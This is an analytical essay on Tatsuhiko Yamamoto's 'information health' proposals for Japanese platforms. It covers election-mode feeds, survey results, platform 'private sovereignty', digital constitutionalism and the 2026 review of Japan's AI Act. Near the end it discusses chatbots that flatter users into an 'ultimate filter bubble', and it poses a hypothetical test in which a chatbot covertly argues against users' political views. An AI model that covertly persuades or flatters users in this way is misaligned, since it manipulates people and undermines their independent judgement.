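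Yamamoto developed a response with Fujio Toriumi, a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo. At a round table on AI and law in October 2023, Toriumi explained why they had framed it in terms of health. He argued that nobody loses from the attention economy in the short term, since users see what they like and companies earn more. The harm comes later, and people are bad at resisting a pleasure for a distant benefit. Food is a partial exception, because people sometimes eat less than they want in order to stay healthy.

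Toriumi and Yamamoto (2022) published their first joint proposal, *Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech*, in January 2022. They defined information health as having some "immunity" to fake news, meaning an ability to judge it critically, acquired through a balanced intake of varied information. They subtitled the proposal a "Digital Diet Declaration", which Toriumi later regretted because it sounded like a call to cut down on information.

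The second version, from May 2023, had a larger team and a broader definition. In *健全な言論プラットフォームに向けて ver2.0*, Toriumi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) described information health as a state in which each person enjoys the "health" that they themselves seek, within the information environment on which democracy depends. Immunity to fake news became one part of this. In their slides for MIC, Toriumi and Yamamoto trace the wording to the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. The team also hoped that a more inclusive definition would reduce the risk of abuse, noting that Nazi Germany had made health a political ideal. Yamamoto's summary of the changes lists new material on generative AI, neuroscience, education, advertising and telecoms companies, along with a survey.

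The third version, *Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech* (Toriumi, Yamamoto and colleagues, October 2024), keeps the broader definition and mainly adds research from a symposium held that March.

The broader definition is safer but harder to use. Someone who wants only celebrity gossip, and gets it, seems to have the information health they seek, despite an unbalanced information diet and perhaps little immunity. This person would be unhealthy under the first definition. The later versions avoid that judgement but leave unclear what a test of information health should measure.

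### Labels, check-ups and an election mode

Many of the measures come from the food analogy. Platforms would label content with its source, date and purpose, much as packaging lists ingredients. Large platforms would also disclose the mix of political, business, entertainment and sports news shown on their home pages. This follows the Broadcasting Act, which requires a balance of programme types on television, but platforms would set their own proportions.

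Users could take a voluntary "information check-up" (情報ドック) showing how varied and reliable their sources are. An avatar could get fat when its owner consumes only sensational content. Anyone unhappy with the result could turn down the personalisation. The team also proposes that advertisers pay for content according to its quality as well as its views, which would address the cause more directly than any check-up.

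Toriumi had already built tools that showed Twitter users how narrow their circle was. They stopped working after Twitter became X and restricted access to its data, and Toriumi said restarting them would cost about ten million yen a year. But platforms may have their own reasons to cooperate. Toriumi and Yamamoto told MIC that, in data from both 2019 and 2021, people who read more varied articles were more likely to keep using a service.

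The boldest proposal is for platforms to change their algorithms in exceptional periods. In "election mode", a platform would reserve space for the parties' policies, favour reliable media, discourage impulsive sharing and restrict microtargeted political adverts. Other modes would cover disasters, epidemics, wars and children. The Japanese text of the first version calls switching modes an obligation, while the second version calls it a responsibility. Both versions support the idea by citing Japan's existing restrictions on election campaigns, such as the ban on door-to-door canvassing.

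But a platform that decides which news sources are reliable during a campaign has the kind of power that worried Zittrain. The team wants platforms to follow published guidelines and monitor their own compliance. This would make favouritism easier to spot, though platforms would still choose the sources.

### What the survey found

The survey behind version 2.0 collected 2,197 responses through a crowdsourcing service on 2 and 3 November 2022. Sixty per cent of respondents were women and only 4% were aged 60 or over, so they did not represent Japan's population. About 54% thought the news they saw had a political leaning, and about 79% thought it leaned towards either serious news or entertainment. Nearly 92% wanted less fake news, but the survey had no question about how to reduce it.

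The survey also covered two terms central to the proposals. A "filter bubble" forms when an algorithm shows people only what it predicts they will like. An "echo chamber" forms when people follow like-minded people and hear their own opinions repeated. Among respondents, 69% had never heard of filter bubbles and 73% of echo chambers.

Even so, 63% agreed at least somewhat with "healthy information consumption", and 68% called it important. The survey defined this as satisfying one's interests while being aware of filter bubbles, echo chambers and fake news and the possibility of encountering them. This definition includes awareness but not balance, so the results show some support for teaching people about their information environment, but little about whether they want more varied information.

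In comments to MIC in June 2023, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business lobby that represents internet companies, argued that echo chambers and filter bubbles did not justify immediate regulation. It said that evidence presented to MIC's study group on platform services had shown their effects to be limited so far.

Independent research gives the association some support. In 2023 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the median American Facebook user got about half of their content from like-minded sources, and that only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content that way. In an experiment during the 2020 election, they cut content from these sources by about a third for some users and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes.

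Toriumi and Yamamoto had said from the first version that the subject needed careful empirical research, and they cited a Japanese book by Tatsuo Tanaka and Satoshi Hamaya whose title means "The Internet Does Not Divide Society". In slides for MIC, Yamamoto also relies less on bubbles, stressing that people don't know what they are being "fed" and suggesting psychological "inoculation", which builds immunity by preparing people for false claims before they meet them. Yamamoto also wonders whether a perfectly clean information environment would be unhealthy. Nyhan's results weaken the idea that a more varied feed will by itself change what people think, but they leave the criticism of advertising incentives largely intact.

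### The freedom to know and the freedom to be picky

In the slides, Yamamoto asks whether information health is just nonsense (戯言) and answers with a Supreme Court ruling from March 1989. Lawrence Repeta, an American lawyer, had sought damages after a judge refused to let him take notes at a trial in Tokyo. The court rejected his claim but held that Article 21 implies a freedom to encounter and take in varied opinions, knowledge and information. It said this freedom is necessary for people to develop their thoughts and personality, and for a real exchange of ideas in a democracy.

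Yamamoto suggests that filter bubbles may in substance restrict this freedom by making people less likely to encounter varied opinions. The claim has a question mark after it in the slides, and the doubt is justified because Facebook users can still open a newspaper, whereas a judge had stopped Repeta from taking notes. The ruling is stronger support for a policy of making varied information easier to find than for a claim that platforms violate anyone's rights.

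Yamamoto also cites Article 25, which guarantees minimum standards of wholesome and cultured living, as a reason for the state to help. But the state must not impose a balanced information diet. Toriumi and Yamamoto derive a "freedom to be a picky eater" (偏食の自由) from the right to pursue happiness in Article 13, and say the constitution leaves each person to decide what makes a good life. If a government could define healthy information, it could also call its critics unhealthy. The proposals warn that this would lead to "information health fascism" and say the danger cannot be overstated.

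The government's job is therefore to help "from the side". It can teach media literacy, make platforms explain how they recommend content, and protect newspapers' bargaining power with those platforms. During elections it should also encourage platforms to take special care of their users' information health. This exception needs scrutiny, because companies take a ministry's encouragement seriously when it regulates them, and a government has the most to gain from influencing the news just before a vote.

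### From study groups to law

LY Corporation's council went further than the joint proposals. The company's predecessor set up the council in January 2021, and the council's interim report in June 2022 dealt with fake news and fact-checking. In its final report, the council argued that education cannot be enough, because the attention economy exploits weaknesses that people can't overcome by effort alone, and called for debate about some regulation of platforms. It distinguished a right to know that serves curiosity from one that supports democracy, and concluded that limits on attention-driven distribution need not conflict with democracy. This is hard to reconcile with the freedom to be a picky eater of information, since somebody would have to decide which kind of curiosity counts. The council could only advise, and a platform company had convened it, but the company did give the Japan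 Fact-check Center 25 million yen over two years.

At MIC, the ideas fitted most easily into education, because teaching people how platforms work raises few constitutional problems. Its study group on digital literacy published a roadmap in June 2023. Regulation was more difficult. MIC set up its study group on information distribution in digital space in November 2023, and Yamamoto chaired its working group. The draft report of 2024 adopted the "substantive guarantee" of free expression and the right to know as a basic principle, close to the wording of Yamamoto's slides. It concluded that companies' voluntary efforts were not enough and proposed requiring large platforms to predict how their services affected the flow of information, reduce the harm and report the results. They would follow guidelines drawn up by companies, civil society, academics and government. The draft also proposed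 checks on advertisers' identities and on adverts before publication.

The Japan Association of New Economy (2024) criticised the draft in comments on 20 August, complaining that it never clearly defined the "soundness" (健全性) of information distribution, a word that can also mean "health". The association also found the study of digital advertising thin, and noted that the report gave hardly any examples of false political information in Japan, even though it was about protecting democracy. It feared that guidelines drawn up within a government framework could lead to official fact-checking. The association's members had an interest in avoiding new duties, but its points about definition and evidence were reasonable.

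The draft's answer was that it dealt with how information circulates and did not judge the information itself. Yamamoto likewise prefers changing the structure to policing individual posts. The draft's distinction works well for rules on payments to users, but less well for the plan to direct advertising towards "high-quality" media, which requires someone to judge quality. The lack of Japanese examples soon became less of a problem, because in November 2024 the governor of Hyogo won re-election after a campaign in which unverified claims spread widely on social media.

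The group issued its final report in September 2024, and MIC passed the remaining questions to a successor. The main law to come out of MIC's work, the Information Distribution Platform Act, came from the platform services study group, which had spent years on online abuse. Its working group had advised against punishing platforms for failing to remove posts, because they might then delete lawful speech and the state would come close to censorship. The Act, which parliament passed in May 2024 and took effect in April 2025, follows this approach. Large platforms must publish their rules for removing posts, give victims a way to complain and normally reply within seven days. MIC's first list of companies under the Act included Google, Meta, X, TikTok and LY Corporation.

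The Act helps people whose rights a post has violated, such as victims of defamation. It does not require platforms to assess their effect on democracy, label content, offer information check-ups or adopt an election mode. Toriumi and colleagues also welcome a 2024 law on smartphone software, but that is a competition law. Among other things, it stops the companies it covers from unfairly favouring their own services in search results. In March 2025 parliament amended the election law to curb indecent campaign posters. The amendment's only provision on social media in elections calls for further study and any necessary measures.

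## Generative AI, platform power and the limits of individualism

The "freedom to be a picky eater" lets each person decide what to read. That freedom is worth less if a service that has learned a person's habits makes most of these decisions first, and does so well enough that the person never objects. In his recent work, Yamamoto asks what happens to the individual the constitution protects when this is normal, and who holds the power that these services exercise.

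### The paradox of personalisation

According to the programme for Keio's 2026 lecture series on AI and human rights, Yamamoto's opening lecture is about whether personalisation really serves the principle of respect for the individual. It appears to, since a shop or news app that once treated everyone alike can now adapt to each customer. The title of Yamamoto's book 〈超個人主義〉の逆説 (The Paradox of "Hyper-Individualism") seems to reflect the same doubt. Read alongside Yamamoto's other work, "hyper-individualism" would mean fitting everything to each person. The paradox is that the system fits it to a prediction of the person, based partly on what similar people did, and a closer fit leaves the person fewer occasions to want something else.

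In *Transcending the Dilemma of "Growth" and "Dignity"*, Yamamoto and Nagai (2025) discuss whether this matters. Seiji Nagai, an executive at the advertising company Dentsu, presented the case for following algorithms. He said that nobody can sort through today's flood of information alone, and that on one view people who follow a well-tuned algorithm make fewer mistakes with much less effort.

Yamamoto agreed that people can't track every use of their data, but gave two reasons for keeping self-determination as a principle. First, somebody always decides, by some criteria. Following an algorithm is justified by people's own choice to leave a decision to it. If they give up that principle, they have no grounds for objecting when a system decides for them in the name of "societal optimization". Second, people used to have privacy simply by staying in their rooms, but their devices now send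 out data from there, so a private sphere exists only where people decide what to share.

In practice, Yamamoto recommends "hybrid decision-making", in which AI does part of the judging and the person decides which part.

The first reason works well against anyone who would abolish choice, but less well against someone who freely gives it up. A student who lets an assistant choose their news, friends and preferred candidates has made one real decision, but may never make another. To protect this student, the principle would also have to guarantee a chance to reconsider, and enough contact with alternatives to make reconsidering likely. Yamamoto also fears that people who get used to having decisions made for them will become willing to hand politics over to AI, which is a plausible but speculative claim about habit.

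### Who set the terms for the contact-tracing app

Yamamoto's interest in platforms as rivals of the state began on the expert panel for Japan's COVID-19 contact app. In *サイバーセキュリティと民主主義* (Cybersecurity and Democracy), a set of lectures from February 2024, Yamamoto recalls that a volunteer group, Code for Japan, had been developing the app and planned to use software from Google and Apple that detects nearby phones. The two companies offered this software only to national health authorities and allowed one app per country, so the government had to reorganise the project at short notice. Two foreign companies were setting the terms for epidemic control, one of the oldest tasks of the sovereign state. France treated this as a matter of sovereignty and built its own app. Yamamoto found it hard to say which country had chosen better.

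The lectures trace the power of platforms to seven sources:

- their size, which an American law of 1996 encouraged by largely freeing them from liability for what users post
- their role as infrastructure, through devices that people keep closer to their bodies than any newspaper or television
- their advantage over governments in data and technology
- the secrecy of their algorithms
- their global reach, which makes them hard to tax or inspect
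- their lobbying
- their ability to stir up emotions and gather users into "tribes"

Yamamoto borrows the phrase "private sovereignty" from the American journalist Rebecca MacKinnon, who observed in 2012 that Facebook's managers acted as legislators, judges, jury and police at once. Modern constitutions were designed to limit the government after the state had removed the power of churches and feudal lords, leaving only the government and individuals. Today a citizen is also a platform user, and a government that wants to reach users often needs the platform's cooperation.

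Several of Yamamoto's examples concern legislation. When Australia's parliament debated a bill in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Google hinted that it might withdraw its service and Facebook temporarily stopped showing news. Parliament passed the law, but with changes that suited the companies. In Japan, a 2022 reform of telecoms law was going to require websites to get users' consent before sending their browsing data to third parties such as advertisers. After lobbying by the Japan Association of New Economy and the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan, the government settled for requiring websites to notify users or publish the fact that they send the data.

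This is considerable influence, but carmakers and banks also lobby and threaten to leave, and few people call them sovereign. The contact app is a better example, because the companies set the conditions under which a state could carry out its own policy. Even so, a civil servant at the discussion after the lecture blamed the government's dependence on its lack of digital skills. France's decision supports this explanation, since France had a choice because it could build its own app.

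Yamamoto also cites Elon Musk's refusal of Ukrainian requests for more help from Starlink, his satellite internet service. The best-known refusal concerned coverage over Crimea. Kei Wakabayashi, who wrote the preface to the published lectures, notes that Starlink had already switched off its service there, reportedly because of American sanctions. Musk also said he would gladly have helped if the US government had asked. In that case, at least, the company was partly following a state.

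### Leviathan, Behemoth and the medieval church

Yamamoto compares platforms to Behemoth, the land monster in the Book of Job. Thomas Hobbes had named the state after Leviathan, the sea monster in the same book. Keio's four-volume series *Monsterizing Platform Power and Law* takes its theme from Yamamoto's comparison. The first volume, KGRI's *Platforms and States*, discusses whether states or platforms should govern the digital realm. Yamamoto edited it with Pauline Türk and Haluna Kawashima. The other volumes cover legal ways to control platforms, the future of democracy, and health, education and work.

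Yamamoto's main historical comparison is between platforms and the medieval Catholic Church. Platforms have code and algorithms where the Church had its own law. They can suspend an account that someone needs for everyday life, much as the Church could excommunicate people. The Church also taxed parishioners, and app developers now complain of an "Apple tax" on sales. Ordinary people can't read an algorithm, just as they could not read a Latin Bible. Facebook's Oversight Board, which Mark Zuckerberg has likened to a supreme court, hears appeals about deleted posts and suspended accounts. Yamamoto admits that equating the two institutions would be far too crude.

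Yamamoto and Kawashima (2025), in *Publication of the Series "Monsterizing Platform Power and Law" (4 Volumes)*, apply the comparison to Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Much of the press saw the technology executives near the Trump family as having submitted to the president. Yamamoto and Kawashima suggest that the executives might equally have been steering him. They recall the coronation of Charlemagne in 800, when the pope crowned the king, leaving it unclear which depended on the other. They decline to predict who will win, noting that Trump and Musk fell out within months.

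The lectures describe three models for future relations between states and platforms. Under a "concordat", named after the treaties between popes and rulers, governments would treat platforms as political actors and negotiate with them. Yamamoto sees the Biden administration's 2023 agreement with AI companies on self-regulation as an early example. Under fusion, which he associates with China, the state absorbs the platforms or directs them from behind the scenes. Under separation, the European approach, platforms stay out of political power and the state governs digital space, much as France separated church and state.

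Yamamoto leans towards the concordat because it is already happening, but he might still come to favour separation. He hesitates because he distrusts governments, and a company able to resist a bad one may be worth having. Platforms suspended accounts after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol in 2021, and in Southeast Asian countries under military rule they can help the opposition.

However, the concordat has a serious weakness, because a government that treats an unelected company as its equal gives it a standing that no voter approved. The comparison with the Church also exaggerates how trapped users are. Medieval Christians had no rival church to join, but people can use several platforms at once and sometimes leave one. Competition law, which the second volume of the series examines alongside constitutional law, can make leaving easier. In the first volume, Lessig (2025) takes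 a milder view of the business itself. In *How to Prevent Behemoth from Turning into a Monster*, he is "not entirely opposed to surveillance capitalism" and judges it by how companies use the data they collect.

### What a constitution can ask of a company

Digital constitutionalism is the project of binding digital technology and private platforms to constitutional values such as rights, democracy and the rule of law. Kento Yamamoto (2023), a different constitutional scholar from Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, concludes in *EU の AI 規則案とデジタル立憲主義* that it is best understood as an umbrella term for several theories. These theories treat private companies as possible holders of power, whom constitutional principles should therefore control. The paper examines the EU's proposed AI Act and finds that the idea was widely shared in the expert group that played an important part in preparing it.

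The obvious objection is that constitutions bind governments, not companies. Companies also have freedoms of their own, and if Article 21's ban on censorship applied to them directly, a platform might have to keep every lie and insult that the state may not prohibit.

In the preface to *AI and the Constitution*, which Yokota discusses, Tatsuhiko Yamamoto argues that the constitution obliges the state to ensure that constitutional principles hold in the marketplace. Companies' duties would then come from ordinary statutes, which the state would have to pass. The state would also have to avoid using platforms to silence critics. Companies would have to publish their rules, explain decisions that affect people and hear complaints. Japan's Information Distribution Platform Act already requires some of this for deleted posts.

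But this answer works only if the state can make platforms obey, and the theory of private sovereignty gives reason to doubt that it can. A constitutional duty to legislate will achieve little if platforms can rewrite any statute they dislike. If statutes do work, platforms seem to be very powerful companies rather than sovereigns. This still seems closer to the truth, since even Australia passed its law. Yamamoto, however, doubts that the EU's recent legislation will be enough to restore the state's control.

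The vocabulary also carries a risk, because a company can set up a "supreme court" and still keep control of the algorithm and the business model, which cause most of the problems Yamamoto describes. Edoardo Celeste's survey of the debate, *Conceptual Approaches to Digital Constitutionalism*, notes that digital constitutionalism has attracted private companies as well as scholars, courts and policymakers.

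### Comfort, faith and outsourced thinking

Generative AI could make these problems more personal. In *Constitutional Law, "Faith", and Science*, a 2026 abstract for the Science Council of Japan, Yamamoto warns of a crisis in science and a possible return to an "age of faith". Modern constitutions separated religion from the state partly to keep conflicts of faith out of public life. Yamamoto thinks the attention economy is bringing such conflicts back as algorithmic "religious wars", in which groups defend stories instead of testing them.

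Generative AI adds two dangers. One is "cognitive offloading", in which people let a machine do their thinking. The other is what Yamamoto calls the "ultimate filter bubble", built around emotional "therapy" instead of evidence. Unlike a news feed, which can only select from what other people have posted, a chatbot can write something new for a single reader and adjust it until it comforts them. The reader may then never encounter the objections that science and democracy depend on people hearing.

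Offloading thinking is not always harmful, since people also use calculators for arithmetic and maps for directions. The danger depends on whether they can still check the answer, and anyone making a constitutional argument needs to specify which kinds of thinking citizens should do themselves. Deciding how to vote is an obvious candidate, but a voter who asks a chatbot to explain two parties' tax plans may end up thinking more about the choice.

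Yamamoto proposes two remedies. The first is a "Constitution for Technology" that would let the public monitor and control the "pastoral power" of big technology companies. The French philosopher Michel Foucault used this term for power that guides people's lives and consciences as a shepherd guides a flock. The second remedy is for the law to adopt a new picture of the person, the "Autonomous Individual 2.0", who is assumed to be vulnerable and would be supported by information health.

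Information health is by far the most developed part of this programme, with definitions, a survey and a list of measures. The comparison with the Church partly explains what "pastoral power" means. Yamamoto says little about the Constitution for Technology beyond its name. He does not specify whether it would be a constitutional amendment, a statute, a treaty or a set of principles, or who would enforce it, which matters because a body strong enough to control the largest companies would also need to be controlled.

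The Autonomous Individual 2.0 is also mostly a label, though hybrid decision-making suggests what such a person might do. It is hard to recognise people's weakness without treating them as incapable. If the law assumes that users can't resist a recommendation, people will ask why it should respect their consent or their vote. Rules for chatbots and feeds could avoid this problem by following the example of consumer law. A cooling-off period assumes that a salesman can pressure people into a purchase, and gives them time to reconsider without deciding for them what to buy.

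### Hidden persuasion and open argument

Yamamoto told Nagai that AI and the attention economy together make it easier to "hack" people's thinking, so that users click as automatically as Pavlov's dog salivated. Yamamoto cites no experiment for this causal claim in the conversation or in the 2026 abstract.

One could test this by having a chatbot argue covertly against its users' political views and comparing the effect with that of an open argument. If the open argument worked better, secrecy would matter less than the word "hack" suggests. People who change their minds after an open argument may be using the slow, deliberate thinking that Yamamoto wants to protect. They could still be misled, and a company with millions of chatbot users could have great influence through open persuasion. But the remedy would then resemble rules on political advertising more than protection against mind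 control.

The ultimate filter bubble would need a different test, because here Yamamoto fears a chatbot that agrees with people and comforts them. Such a chatbot might make people more certain, or less willing to listen to others, without changing their opinions. Whether people reason worse after years of handing their thinking to AI is a separate question, and it would take much longer to answer.

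### The X Dignity Center

In 2024, Keio set up the X Dignity Center, which Yamamoto co-directs, to study such questions. The center brings together researchers from the humanities and sciences to reconsider human dignity as the boundaries between humans and AI, and between humans and nature, become less clear. Its *The Attention Economy and Informational Health* describes one of its projects. The researchers plan to measure the social, political and economic effects of the attention economy, and to study its effects on the brain and mind with two other groups at the center. They also want to build recommender systems based on information health, which would finally let them test whether people like using such systems.

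The project needs the evidence, since its own description includes the popular claim that smartphones have cut the human attention span to less than a goldfish's, which no good research supports.

The center's members include Toriumi, Mizutani, psychologists, economists and lawyers, as well as people from Dentsu and the news app SmartNews. Companies have data and products that academics can't easily get, but they have an interest in the center's conclusions. Nagai sits on the center's advisory board, and his conversation with Yamamoto first appeared as an advertisement in a business magazine. In it, Yamamoto suggested being cautious about using people's viewing data to recommend content, but more flexible about using it for targeted advertising. This is hard to reconcile with the story in *Frightening Big Data*, where a company inferred a man's health worries and used them to sell him diet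 food.

Yamamoto also continues to advise the government. According to Yamamoto and Nagai, these roles include member of the Cabinet Office's Consumer Commission and chair of MIC's study group on digital literacy. Yamamoto also chairs a group on international data governance at the Digital Agency, which is in charge of Japan's digital policy.

### Japan's AI Act and its review

Japan's main statute on AI gives the government little power over companies. Parliament passed the AI Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The act set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. The government can gather information, analyse cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and offer guidance and advice. Businesses are supposed to cooperate, but face no penalty if they don't.

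In autumn 2026 the Cabinet Office convened a working group to review the law. Its chair is George Shishido, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Tokyo, and Yamamoto is not among its seven members. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a news report, describes the draft that officials presented on 11 November. Providers of AI above a certain level of performance would have to take safety measures against specified risks and report to the government. The government could recommend improvements and, if necessary, issue orders backed by penalties. The group has not yet decided what that level of performance should be. EU law and some American state laws use the amount of computing power used to train a model, but one member argued that this amount will keep falling and that regulators also need to measure what a model can do.

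The draft fits Yamamoto's preference for regulating how an organisation runs its systems rather than waiting for a harmful act. At the group's first meeting, one member pointed out that the current Act lets the government analyse a case only after someone's rights have been violated. Duties to take precautions and report would apply earlier.

The proposed duties are narrow, however. The group was a response to fears that advanced AI could endanger people's lives, and officials asked companies about risks such as cyberattacks and terrorism with biological or nuclear weapons. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover other risks and all risks from less powerful systems. The new duties would therefore probably not apply to a comforting chatbot or a recruiter's scoring program.

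The officials also asked six companies for their views, including Google and the Japanese branches of Anthropic and OpenAI. Enforcement against foreign companies is one of the main open questions. 日本時事新聞 reports a warning from the first meeting that if Japan can't enforce its rules against them, the burden will fall on Japanese companies alone.
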